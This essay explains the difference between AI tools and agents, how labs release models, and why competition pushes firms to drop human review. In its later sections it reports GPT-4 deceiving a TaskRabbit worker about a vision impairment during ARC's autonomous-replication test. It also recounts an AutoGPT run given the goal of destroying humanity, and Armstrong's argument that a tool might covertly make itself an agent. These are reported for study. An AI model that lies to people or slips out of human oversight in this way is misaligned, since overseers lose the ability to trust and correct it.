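# Why AI tools get used as agents, and whether labs should withhold powerful language models

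## What separates an AI tool from an AI agent, and what does it mean to release a language model?

An AI tool gives a person information or a proposal, and the person decides what to do with it. An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Both usually run on large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that build these models decide who may use them. Some let anyone download a model, others sell access over the internet, and occasionally a company withholds a finished model from the public. Since 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse, researchers have argued over when such caution makes sense. The difference between tools and agents matters to these decisions because a model that a company tests as an adviser may end up making payments or running code for somebody else.

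### From text to action

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with code that uses them to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that each number sets the strength of a connection in a network of simple processing units, and that training adjusts these connections whenever the network guesses wrong. A language model guesses a missing word or part of a word. *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) describes the later stages of training. Developers train the model further on examples of helpful answers. Then people compare pairs of its answers, a second program learns to predict which answer they prefer, and more training makes the model more likely to give answers that this program scores highly.

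The result is still a program that takes in text and returns text. Many current models also handle images, but that makes no difference here. The model returns its answer and stops. It has no access to the exchange later unless someone supplies the earlier text again. If it writes "I have refunded your £40", no money moves, because nothing connects its output to a bank.

A language model is easy to connect to other software because programs already control each other through text. A short line in the right format makes a calculator compute a sum or a database return a record. Lazar points out that language models, which are good at imitating what people write, can also learn to write these lines and to judge when one would help.

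### One refund, handled two ways

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken. An employee pastes the message into a chat window and asks for a reply. The model drafts a polite one and suggests a full refund. The employee looks up the order, changes a sentence, sends the email and issues the refund. The model is used here as a tool, because it proposes a response and a person decides what to do and does it.

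In the other arrangement, called agent use, a program checks the inbox every few minutes and nobody pastes anything. When the kettle message arrives, the program sends it to the model with the shop's returns policy and a list of functions, which are small pieces of software that look up an order, issue a refund, send an email or pass the case to a human. The model outputs a line of text naming the look-up function and the order number. The program runs that function, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The model then outputs the name of the refund function and an amount, and the program instructs the payment company to pay. Next, the model outputs a reply to the customer, which the program sends. The employee may not learn about the case until the end of the month.

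The program in the second arrangement is a scaffold, which is ordinary software that feeds a model's outputs back to it and carries out the actions they name. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists an agent's components as a model, functions and written instructions. A loop keeps the model running until it gives a final answer or reaches another stopping point, such as a maximum number of turns. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", and says developers can build many such patterns in a few lines of code. Both companies use refunds as a stock example.

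The vocabulary is awkward. Engineers call the functions "tools", so in technical papers "tool use" often means a model's ability to call them, which is a step towards agent use in the sense above. The older contrast between tools and agents comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who put it forward in 2011. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on why competition favours agents, quotes him at length. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. He reduced the difference to a single step:

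- A tool (1) calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given data D, and (2) presents the calculation to the user.
- An agent (1) makes the same calculation and (2) executes A.

A language model fits the first step only loosely, because nobody gives it an explicit P to maximise. The second step applies unchanged. The line of text that names a £40 refund can go to an employee's screen or to the payment company.

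### Where the difference lies

Both arrangements use the same weights, but they differ in the scaffold, the permissions (whether the program has the password to the payment account, and up to what sum) and the point at which a person has to agree. The shop could make the program wait before each refund until an employee clicks "yes". That employee would be a human in the loop, a person who must approve an output or action before it takes effect. OpenAI recommends such oversight for large refunds, cancelled orders and payments until confidence in the agent grows. If the shop required approval only for refunds above £100, the program could refund a £30 kettle by itself but would have to wait for an employee to approve a refund for a £400 television.

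The difference between a tool and an agent is one of degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows this by keeping the model, its functions and its computer the same and varying only the user's role. The test request is a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest of five levels, the user is an "operator" who plans the work and reads the sources while the system suggests search queries and summaries. At the next three levels, the user is a collaborator, a consultant and then an approver. At the highest level, the user is an "observer" who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but has no other influence. The name "approver" is misleading because the system takes most of its steps without approval. The user steps in only when the system needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that somebody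 marked as consequential. Under the definitions above, the approver level is therefore agent use, and only the operator level is clearly tool use.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers do seem able to limit a system's autonomy, but they or their customers may not keep choosing the lower levels of autonomy. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch to automatic approval.

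Human approval can also be a formality. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver level, where people who lose interest approve things they have not read. If a shop employee accepts every refund a system suggests, the system is close to an agent, though payments take longer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, has a level called decision support, at which the system never acts on its surroundings but its flaws can still do harm by making human decisions worse.

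*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of "agent", and the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI's definition stresses independence. Anthropic's depends on who directs the process: a system is a "workflow" if programmers fixed the sequence of steps in advance, and an agent only if the model chooses its own steps. By that test, a fixed workflow that sorts complaints and pays refunds overnight is not an agent, even though nobody approves the payments. For questions of safety and release, a more useful test is whether a person must approve the system's actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to this test when it describes agents as systems that act in the world "with limited human oversight".

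The word "misuse" usually suggests a criminal, so it needs similar care. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) names unintentional misuse alongside the malicious kind, and using a tool as an agent is often unintentional misuse. Someone misuses a model in this sense when they use it as an agent but its developer built, tested or licensed it for advice. The shop manager who connects a drafting assistant to the payment account means no harm and may well save customers time. But the developer tested how good the drafts were for an employee who would check them, not what happens when nobody checks. Where a developer sells a model for use in agents, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do, using it as an agent is not in itself misuse.

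### What a developer can still control after release

Releasing a model means giving people outside the company some way to use it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a model is both information, in a file that people can copy, inspect and pass on, and an instrument that does things when it runs on a suitable computer. AI researchers traditionally shared the file. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, describes how they uploaded code and trained models along with their papers so that others could check the results, and how the systems had a kind of "diplomatic immunity" as objects of science first and machines second.

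A developer can instead keep the model file and let outsiders use the model only through an interface, where the developer can set rules, monitor use and cut users off. Shevlane calls this structured access. It needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could train it without medical text, or turn away applicants who plan to offer diagnoses. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Use controls do little without them, since anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove its restrictions.

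Releasing only part of a model works badly. Researchers at Microsoft worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the complete model. Shevlane's explanation is that partial information gives a user either too little for any purpose or enough for every purpose.

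The usual interface for structured access is an API, through which outsiders' programs send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. OpenAI's API for GPT-3 was Shevlane's early example. Solaiman places the API on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted (a chat window, for instance), API, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are public as well. Staged release is really a timetable, since a developer can go through the other levels step by step. If the concern is control, these five options cover most cases:

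| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can change or take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Its own staff | All use, if it keeps records | Everything, barring theft |
| Selected partners | Organisations it picks | Partners' requests, if the model stays on its computers | Each partner's access, but not weights that a partner has downloaded |
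| API with review | Applicants whose plans it approves | Requests and outputs, which it can compare with the approved plan | Rules, filters, the model itself, each user's access |
| Open API | Anyone who signs up | Requests and outputs, with less knowledge of who sends them | The same as with review, though usually after the fact |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file and has the hardware | Very little | Future versions only |

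Developers' control drops most at the last row, where people can download the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after release: watch for abuse, limit the number of requests, block a user, update the safeguards, and withdraw the model. A developer loses all of these powers over downloaded copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes some partial remedies. Developers can build hidden signals into a model, either watermarks in its output or fingerprints that let them trace a modified version back to its source, but both are harder to sustain once the weights are public. They can also study abuse of similar models behind APIs to infer what people do with the downloaded ones.

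In every row above the last, access can spread beyond the people it was meant for. Solaiman notes that approved users can share a password or a screen, and that a developer who gives the weights to selected users cannot count on them to keep the file private. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

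Publishing a model's weights does not give everyone the means to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a model available, from access, which depends on whether people can afford and manage to run it. The paper estimated that running the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on one's own machines took at least $200,000 worth of processors, even in compressed form. Most individuals cannot afford that, but companies and governments can, and others can rent the hardware or use smaller models that run on a personal computer.

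None of the five options settles whether outsiders will use the model as a tool or as an agent, because users control the scaffold, the permissions and the approval step. Toh and Jain observe that anyone can build an open-weight model into an agent without the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge. A developer that offers a model through an API can see the requests but not what happens next. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million function calls made through the company's API. Anthropic could see Claude ordering financial trades but could not tell whether anyone carried them out. Some may have been simulations, and a person may have later reviewed the output in other cases. A developer that releases a model can forbid agent use, discourage it or watch for signs of it, but cannot fully choose the role in which people use the model. Releasing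 a model as an adviser therefore also means, to some extent, releasing whatever agents its users can build from it.

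## Why would competition push people to use AI tools as agents?

People who can use a model to advise them or to act for them often have a practical reason to let it act, because the work gets done sooner and costs less. The debate over whether these advantages will lead to the use of agents across an economy began before today's language models existed. It started with a proposal to make advanced AI safer by having it only give advice and letting people act.

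### Karnofsky's case for tool mode

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, a small research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The group expected a future AI far more intelligent than people to be an agent that would reshape the world to fit its goals, and it wanted a theory for getting those goals right. Karnofsky put the chance that an AI built on such a theory would lead to disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, partly because nobody could test the theory before relying on it.

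He preferred advanced AI to work as Google Maps does, computing the best action and displaying it instead of executing it. He wanted the display to include the action's likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Programmers could choose this version wherever the calculation was a separate part of the program, which he believed was true of nearly all software. IBM's Watson, which answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily list its top answers with a score for each.

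Karnofsky called this "tool mode" and thought people should picture advanced AI this way by default. He expected it to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, since a program that only scores and displays options has no reason to trick anyone.

Karnofsky also addressed the worry that a tool would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could work from a fixed set of data, perhaps with a few safe actions such as querying Google, and recommend that people collect more. Others had told him that teams would build agents anyway, to gain power and get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so the solution was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This answers the institute, but teams would still face competitive pressure to build agents, and tool mode doesn't protect anyone from a team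 that chooses not to use it.

By 2016 he was less confident in the tool approach. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. The newer methods also made it very hard to see how a program reached its answer, which he had counted on being able to do. He still thought the approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

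### The human as the slowest step

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The "want" in the title is figurative. Branwen claims that people will prefer agents because agents are worth more money and end up more intelligent.

The economic part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the steps that stay slow take up a growing share of the total time. Suppose a program takes 10 minutes to prepare a decision on an insurance claim, and an employee takes another 10 to review it. If the insurer switches to a program that is ten times as fast, preparation takes 1 minute, but the total only falls from 20 minutes to 11 because the review still takes 10. If the insurer also drops the review, the total falls to 1 minute.

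| Speed of the program | Minutes per claim with review | Minutes per claim without review | Gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 | 2 times as fast |
| 10 times faster | 11 | 1 | 11 times as fast |
| 100 times faster | 10.1 | 0.1 | 101 times as fast |

In general, if the machine's work originally takes M minutes, the review takes H minutes and the program becomes k times faster, dropping the review makes the whole process 1 + kH/M times as fast, so the last column of the table grows with k. An insurer that kept its reviewers when the program was slow has a much stronger reason to remove them once it is fast, even if the reviewers are as good as ever. Branwen adds that the gain may justify replacing them with an AI that is worse in many respects, if it is cheaper or faster.

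The calculation measures only how long one claim takes. An insurer can hire ten reviewers and clear ten times as many claims, so the main cost of review in insurance is wages. Delay matters more in a business where a few seconds decide who gets the deal. An insurer can also have a person check only one claim in ten. With the faster program, this reduces the average time per claim to 2 minutes, which achieves most of the time savings and keeps a person involved. But the other nine claims go through without anyone's approval, so the program is already being used as an agent.

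Branwen also argues that people want results more than advice. They want to be at their destination without driving, and would rather have a trading profit than an excellent tip that is good for a few microseconds. Branwen expects reviewers to get worse with time, because people who oversee a reliable machine lose the skill to check it, as drivers who follow their GPS do. They may eventually introduce more errors than they correct. Branwen attributes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents to human error and doubts that pilots make flying safer overall, but this evidence is weak because accident records leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

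According to the essay, law, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing together (a hacked fleet of drones, for example) may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some jobs, "but the pressure will always be there".

### Chess, trading and drones

Branwen's best example of a human reviewer becoming less useful is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the program and helped it win by choosing among its suggestions. Branwen says that from about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution shrank to preparing openings.

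Chess since then fits this account. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned the game by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and have days to think about a move, the great majority of top games now end in draws, so a talented human can add little. But people are unusually easy to replace in chess, because the rules are complete, the program has full information about the board, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In insurance, an employee may know that a street flooded last week when the program has only a file that doesn't mention it.

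In high-speed trading, waiting for a person makes a program too slow to compete. Branwen points out that if a person accounted for half of the time a trading program takes to decide, no improvement to the program could more than double its speed, a crippling handicap against rivals with nobody in the loop. Trading without a person in the loop can also be expensive. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent out unintended orders for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $400 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight under a rule that requires brokers to have controls which block orders above preset limits, but regulators did not require a person to approve each order. People now set the limits in advance and can halt the program, but the program makes the trades itself.

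This supports Branwen's point about speed but is little evidence about judgement. As a commenter on another essay about tools and agents wrote, high-speed trading programs "are not adaptive in a general sense", and their main advantage is speed. Firms let them act alone within a narrow set of instructions. A pension fund that changes its investments four times a year doesn't need that speed, so it has no similar reason to replace its committee with software.

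Branwen's third case is military drones. The essay described a US Air Force that could not hire and keep enough drone pilots, pressure that was reducing human control to a formality, and a Pentagon moving towards full autonomy despite its assurances. Events have since moved in that direction. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that drones used in Libya had been able to attack without a data link to an operator, though it did not establish that they had killed anyone that way. In Ukraine, radio jamming has given both sides a reason for autonomy unrelated to the speed of human thought, because an operator who loses the connection cannot approve a strike. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each target.

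### Acting in order to get better answers

The second half of Branwen's argument is that even people who only want good answers should prefer an agent, because a system that chooses what to look at, compute and try will learn more than one that takes whatever data it receives. For example, a program trained to tell cats from dogs on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat can score well by always answering "dog". A program that can ask for more examples would ask for more photos of cats.

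A toy problem shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose a program has to find the melting point of a material, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. If it receives measurements at random temperatures, each marked "solid" or "liquid", it needs about a thousand before some are likely to fall close enough to the melting point on both sides. If it can choose the temperatures, it tries 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and halves the range each time. Ten measurements are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Reaching an error of ε takes roughly 1/ε random examples but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones. Few real problems divide so neatly. Elsewhere the essay gives gains of 50% or more for adaptive experiments over naive designs, which is useful but much smaller.

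Branwen also gives examples of working systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because it reached positions that never appeared in the human games. YouTube switched from predicting the next video a person would watch to a reinforcement-learning method that accounts for the later effects of its recommendations. A lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and explained that the method could "lead the users toward a different state", which some users might object to.

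The essay adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. Let T be the set of strategies open to a tool, which can only communicate, and let A be the set open to an agent, which can also act. An agent can always decline to act, so A contains every strategy in T. The best strategy in a set cannot be worse than the best strategy in a smaller set inside it, so if V is the value of the result:

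best V in A ≥ best V in T

Branwen assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting when acting doesn't help, and that it operates long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring. He also acknowledges that the proof allows for tools to perform as well as agents.

The bigger weakness is that the proof compares the best possible strategies, while a buyer gets whatever strategy training produces. A shop manager who gives a new employee the password to the payment account gives that employee more options. The best option is at least as good as before, but the shop may still lose money. If V leaves out the cost of accidents, the inequality also doesn't show whether the agent is worth having once that cost is included.

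Much of the evidence in this half of the essay also concerns a system's internal choices. Branwen counts it as a kind of action when a network gives more weight to some words than to others, or computes for longer on a hard question. A system can do all of this and still only show its answer to a person, who decides what to do. Searching the web goes a little further, but Karnofsky had already allowed a tool a few safe ways to collect data. So the intelligence argument supports agent use mainly where a system has to change something in the world to find out what happens, such as by running a laboratory experiment or trying different prices on real customers.

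Language models pose a problem for both sides. They acquired very broad abilities mostly by passively predicting a fixed body of text, and Branwen's argument would not have led anyone to expect so much from a tool. But the essay now includes a remark that GPT-3, which was trained this way, was strikingly good at imitating agents. A model that can predict what a competent person would do next needs little more than a scaffold to start doing it.

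### When the best advice is to automate

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave another reason why tools might not stay tools. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which is intelligent and perhaps able to improve itself, so for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this without saying so, for example by copying the software into another design or by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

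Readers raised good objections. One wrote that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" restricts the tool but not the plan, which may still describe an agent. Another reader complained that the hypotheticals were vague and doubted that tools developed step by step from today's harmless ones would suddenly behave this way. The argument does need a tool that searches over very broad plans and has a model of its own abilities, so it doesn't apply to Google Maps, which does neither.

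A tool can also become an agent in a more ordinary way. If a manager asks a language model how to cut the cost of handling refunds, "let software issue the small ones" is sensible advice, and a human consultant would probably give it too. The manager can then use the same model to carry it out. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, a systems administrator described doing this routinely. He would write a program that answered a question, and once it did so reliably, he would let it act with as little human input as possible. He called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression just in process automation". It took him long experience and many errors to learn to do this without the programs making a mess, and they still surprised him. In his account, he never decides to build an agent, but each step towards one saves him some work.

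### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, offers the most developed alternative to this picture. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that we should think of advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single mind with goals. AI systems are products of research and development, and they provide services, such as translating a document or designing a part. As people automate research and development, that becomes a service too, and the collection can then produce a new service for almost any task. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services would be as capable as the superintelligent agent that worried Karnofsky's opponents, but no component would have to pursue a broad goal.

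Drexler argues that a general, open-ended agent offers no compelling value, because customers pay for particular tasks and developers already do those tasks by combining specialised parts. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers would have separate components for vision, planning and speech. He also thinks human oversight of design work adds value, whereas Branwen would see it as a bottleneck. Drexler's view is plausible for something like a house, since clients' reactions to the drawings help show what they want.

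Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, writes in his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* that research on basic AI technology could run without human involvement, so review need not slow it down. Delay would matter only in deployed applications, where people expect human involvement and companies have an economic incentive to provide it because it makes the system behave better. Companies would probably delegate tactical tasks that need quick reactions to AI and leave important strategic decisions to people.

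Drexler's account of self-driving cars suggests another way to reduce the human work that oversight requires. When N cars pool their experience, they gather a given amount of it in 1/N of the time, and each car bears 1/N of the cost of training. They can also share human advice. If every common situation required advice the first time it came up, a car learning alone would need help intolerably often, but in a fleet of a million, advice given to one car could be used by all of them. This answers the calculation about insurance claims, which assumed that a person looks at each case separately. The insurer could instead have its employees decide each new *kind* of claim once.

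After that first decision, however, the software handles every similar claim without approval. Drexler accepts this, because he counts agents with bounded tasks as one kind of service. He rejects the general agent with open-ended goals, whereas Branwen's economic argument is about removing a person from a particular decision. A program that pays small refunds overnight is consistent with both accounts, so even if Drexler's argument is entirely right, it does not show that people will keep approving what AI systems do.

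Drexler also warns that linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he sees "no bright line between agents and non-agents". He singles out systems built to make as much money as possible as particularly difficult. A customer who just wants to be richer might need an open-ended agent, unlike one who wants a bridge.

### Can narrow tools win anyway?

Some writers expect economics to favour narrow systems for more practical reasons. *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*, a forum post from 2022, predicted that companies would distil large general models, training smaller ones to reproduce the useful part of their behaviour. The smaller models would be faster and easier to audit, and slow-moving industries would adopt them gradually. But the post also expected these services to "gain autonomy, producing more value at lower cost". Narrow systems can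 be agents too, and their lower cost is a reason to run more of them unsupervised. Commenters also objected that profitable narrow products would not stop laboratories from pursuing general ones.

Others argue that humanity can get most of what it wants from AI without autonomy. One reader of the essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* agreed that narrow AI could deliver almost everything specific that people hope for from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. These hopes include treatments for ageing and better ways to limit climate change. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) likewise argues for closing off the path to AGI and building something else.

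They may well be right about the total benefit, but competition depends on differences between competitors. Suppose one hospital gets 90% of the possible savings from software that reads scans and recommends follow-up appointments, and a second hospital gets the rest by letting the software book them. Patients as a group lose little if every hospital stops at 90%, but the first hospital still has higher costs than the second, and a manager there will notice. Hospitals would keep settling for "most of the value" only if they had a shared rule, or if patients preferred the hospital with more human involvement.

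In 2023, readers of an effective altruism forum tried to score the old predictions in a discussion called *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*. One thought that AI was heading towards agents by default and that only coordination could prevent it. He said he would consider himself very wrong if, five years later, the best systems still could not take a long series of actions without people. Another thought both camps had done badly, because GPT-4 was far more general than Karnofsky's side had expected and yet "extremely non-agentic", which was a reasonable description at the time. The leading models of 2026 do take long series of actions, so the first reader's test has come out in favour of agents two years before his deadline.

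Developers have pushed in the same direction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that labs make their systems more agentic because users want it and investors are excited by it. It quotes a January 2025 prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Such statements are good evidence that companies expected to make money from agents, but not that their customers benefited from removing human review.

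### What a reviewer is worth

Whether it pays to remove the reviewer depends on a few quantities that differ from job to job. Let p be the chance that the system gets a case wrong, c the share of its mistakes that a reviewer catches, L the loss from a mistake that gets through, and w the cost of one review, including wages and delay. Keeping the reviewer pays when:

p × c × L > w

As software improves, paying someone to check its decisions can stop being worthwhile, even if the reviewer works as well as before. Suppose reviewing a claim costs an insurer £5, the program is wrong once in 100 claims and the reviewer catches 80% of its mistakes. Review then saves money only if the average mistake costs more than £625. If the program improves until it is wrong once in 1,000 claims, that threshold rises to £6,250. If reviewers also get bored and catch only 40% of the mistakes, it rises to £12,500.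 The case for keeping reviewers is weaker still if they turn right decisions into wrong ones, as the later advanced-chess players did.

The argument from liability concerns L, because a company counts only the losses it expects to bear. If a wrongly rejected customer gives up, the insurer may lose nothing, so it will drop the review sooner than its customers would like. Courts and regulators can make the company pay for the harm or require a person's signature. Liability works less well against rare catastrophes, because a firm worth £10 million cannot pay for £1 billion of damage and has little reason to plan as if it could. Even a firm that bears its own losses may choose speed. Knight Capital bore the losses from its own mistakes, but it still traded without a person approving each order.

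Competition matters mainly through w. A company without rivals can keep paying for reviewers out of its profits. If its rivals have stopped paying for them, it has to earn less or charge more, and it can charge more only if customers see the difference in quality and will pay for it. People pay for a doctor's judgement, but hardly anyone would pay extra to have a person approve a £30 refund.

Amdahl's law also gives some support for keeping human review, because the slowest step dominates the total time, and that step is often something other than a person checking. If a bridge takes two years to build and an engineer spends a week checking the design, dropping the check would save about 1% of the time, and a mistake could kill people. The pressure to remove the human is strongest where there are many quick cases and mistakes do little harm to whoever runs the system, as with refunds.

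## How have language models been turned into agents in practice?

People started building agents out of language models years before the models were good enough. OpenAI opened its GPT-3 API to a first group of outsiders in June 2020. Within weeks, someone had connected the model to a command line, where users type instructions to a computer, and tried to make it operate on its own. GPT-3 could write a plausible command, but it made too many mistakes to complete a long task. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web, follow links and copy out passages. WebGPT took many steps without approval, but only to answer a question, so it was close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, which allowed for a few safe ways to collect data.

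Branwen's claim that agents are worth more than tools explains why people kept trying to turn language models into agents, but not when they would succeed. For several years, most attempts failed.

### The GPT-4 loop test

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, test whether the model could replicate autonomously. According to *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, a later paper on language model agents (LMAs) from the same evaluators, this requires a system to, among other things, make money, spend it on computing power, and install its own weights and scaffold on new machines.

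GPT-4 could only return text, so ARC first had to turn it into an agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, ARC used "a simple read-execute-print loop". The loop works like the program that handled the shop's refunds, except that the model writes out its reasoning and its own code instead of picking from a short list of functions.

The model could also delegate by writing instructions for a fresh copy of itself. This helps because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once. For example, a copy can deal with a long error message and send a single line back to the original.

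ARC wanted to know whether this program could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust if it ran on a rented server with a little money and an account for a language model API. ARC also tested it on smaller tasks, such as tricking a particular person with a fraudulent email and installing an open-source language model on a new server. GPT-4 could do parts of this work, but it failed at autonomous replication.

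In the test's most famous exchange, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. OpenAI reports that the model, which ARC had told to reason aloud, wrote that it should make up an excuse, and then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle. The exchange is good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie in the middle of a task, but weak evidence that the model could act independently, because a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for it.

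The failure to replicate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ARC tested early versions of GPT-4 with a basic scaffold and did no further training of its own. *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks* recommends that assessments consider the most powerful agents people might eventually create from a model, with better scaffolds and more training. Developers usually test a model before release, but users can keep improving their scaffolds for as long as they have access to it.

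### AutoGPT, commercial agents and OpenClaw

Users began turning GPT-4 into an agent almost immediately. On 30 March 2023, 16 days after GPT-4's release, Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, published AutoGPT, a free program that did roughly what ARC's loop had done. The user typed in a goal, and AutoGPT had GPT-4 break it into steps, search the web, read and write files and run code. By default it asked the user to approve each step. The user could also approve a batch in advance or switch to a "continuous mode" that never asked, which the instructions described as potentially dangerous. One anonymous user ran it in continuous mode with the goal of destroying humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets.

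Within about a month of its release, more than 100,000 people had bookmarked AutoGPT on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. But it was not very useful, because it often got stuck in loops, lost track of what it had already done and ran up a bill with OpenAI. AutoGPT offered hardly any of the economic advantage that Branwen's argument is about, so its popularity came from curiosity and from what people hoped it would become.

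Nine days after GPT-4's release, OpenAI announced plugins that connected ChatGPT to other companies' services. In the same month, Microsoft researchers laid out a plan to give language models access to millions of APIs, for tasks from ordering pizza to controlling a television. *LLMs and Tool Use*, a 2023 Schneier on Security essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes the plan and compares it to letting a toddler loose in a weapons depot. Schneier and Sanders suggested that sensitive transactions should perhaps require a verified human in the loop, even if that caused delays.

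The first commercial agents mostly kept a person involved. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser on OpenAI's computers to book tables and fill shopping baskets. At first, only American customers who paid $200 a month could use it. Operator handed control back to the user for passwords and card numbers, and prompted the user for approval before placing an order. Anthropic released Claude Code to the public the following month. It works on the user's own files and, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), originally prompted the user for approval before every command and file change.

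Coding agents spread fastest. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic also reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code's users use it for an average of 20 hours a week.

OpenClaw took the same approach outside programming. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, published it in November 2025 under an earlier name. It is a free scaffold that runs on the user's computer and works with models from several companies. The user sends it requests through an ordinary messaging app, and it can run commands, control the browser, and read and send email if the user connects an account. It can also start itself at intervals to check for tasks. In early 2026 it reached 100,000 bookmarks much faster than AutoGPT had, and in February OpenAI hired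 Steinberger to work on personal agents.

Bookmarks are a better measure of interest than of use, but by then the models could do the work. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*, written by a software engineer in early 2026, puts the turning point at Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Before that, he writes, getting reliable value out of coding agents took expertise and careful planning. Afterwards, he spent a weekend building most of a system that connected Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and other services, without looking at the code. AutoGPT had the same basic loop in 2023. Better scaffolds helped, but the largest change was in the models, which made fewer mistakes and recovered from more of them.

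### How often people let agents act alone

The best data on whether people keep approving what an agent does comes from Claude Code. In early 2026, Anthropic found that new users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic attributes this to experienced users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but a person who approves every step has less need to interrupt, so a higher rate of interruptions does not prove that people are watching closely.

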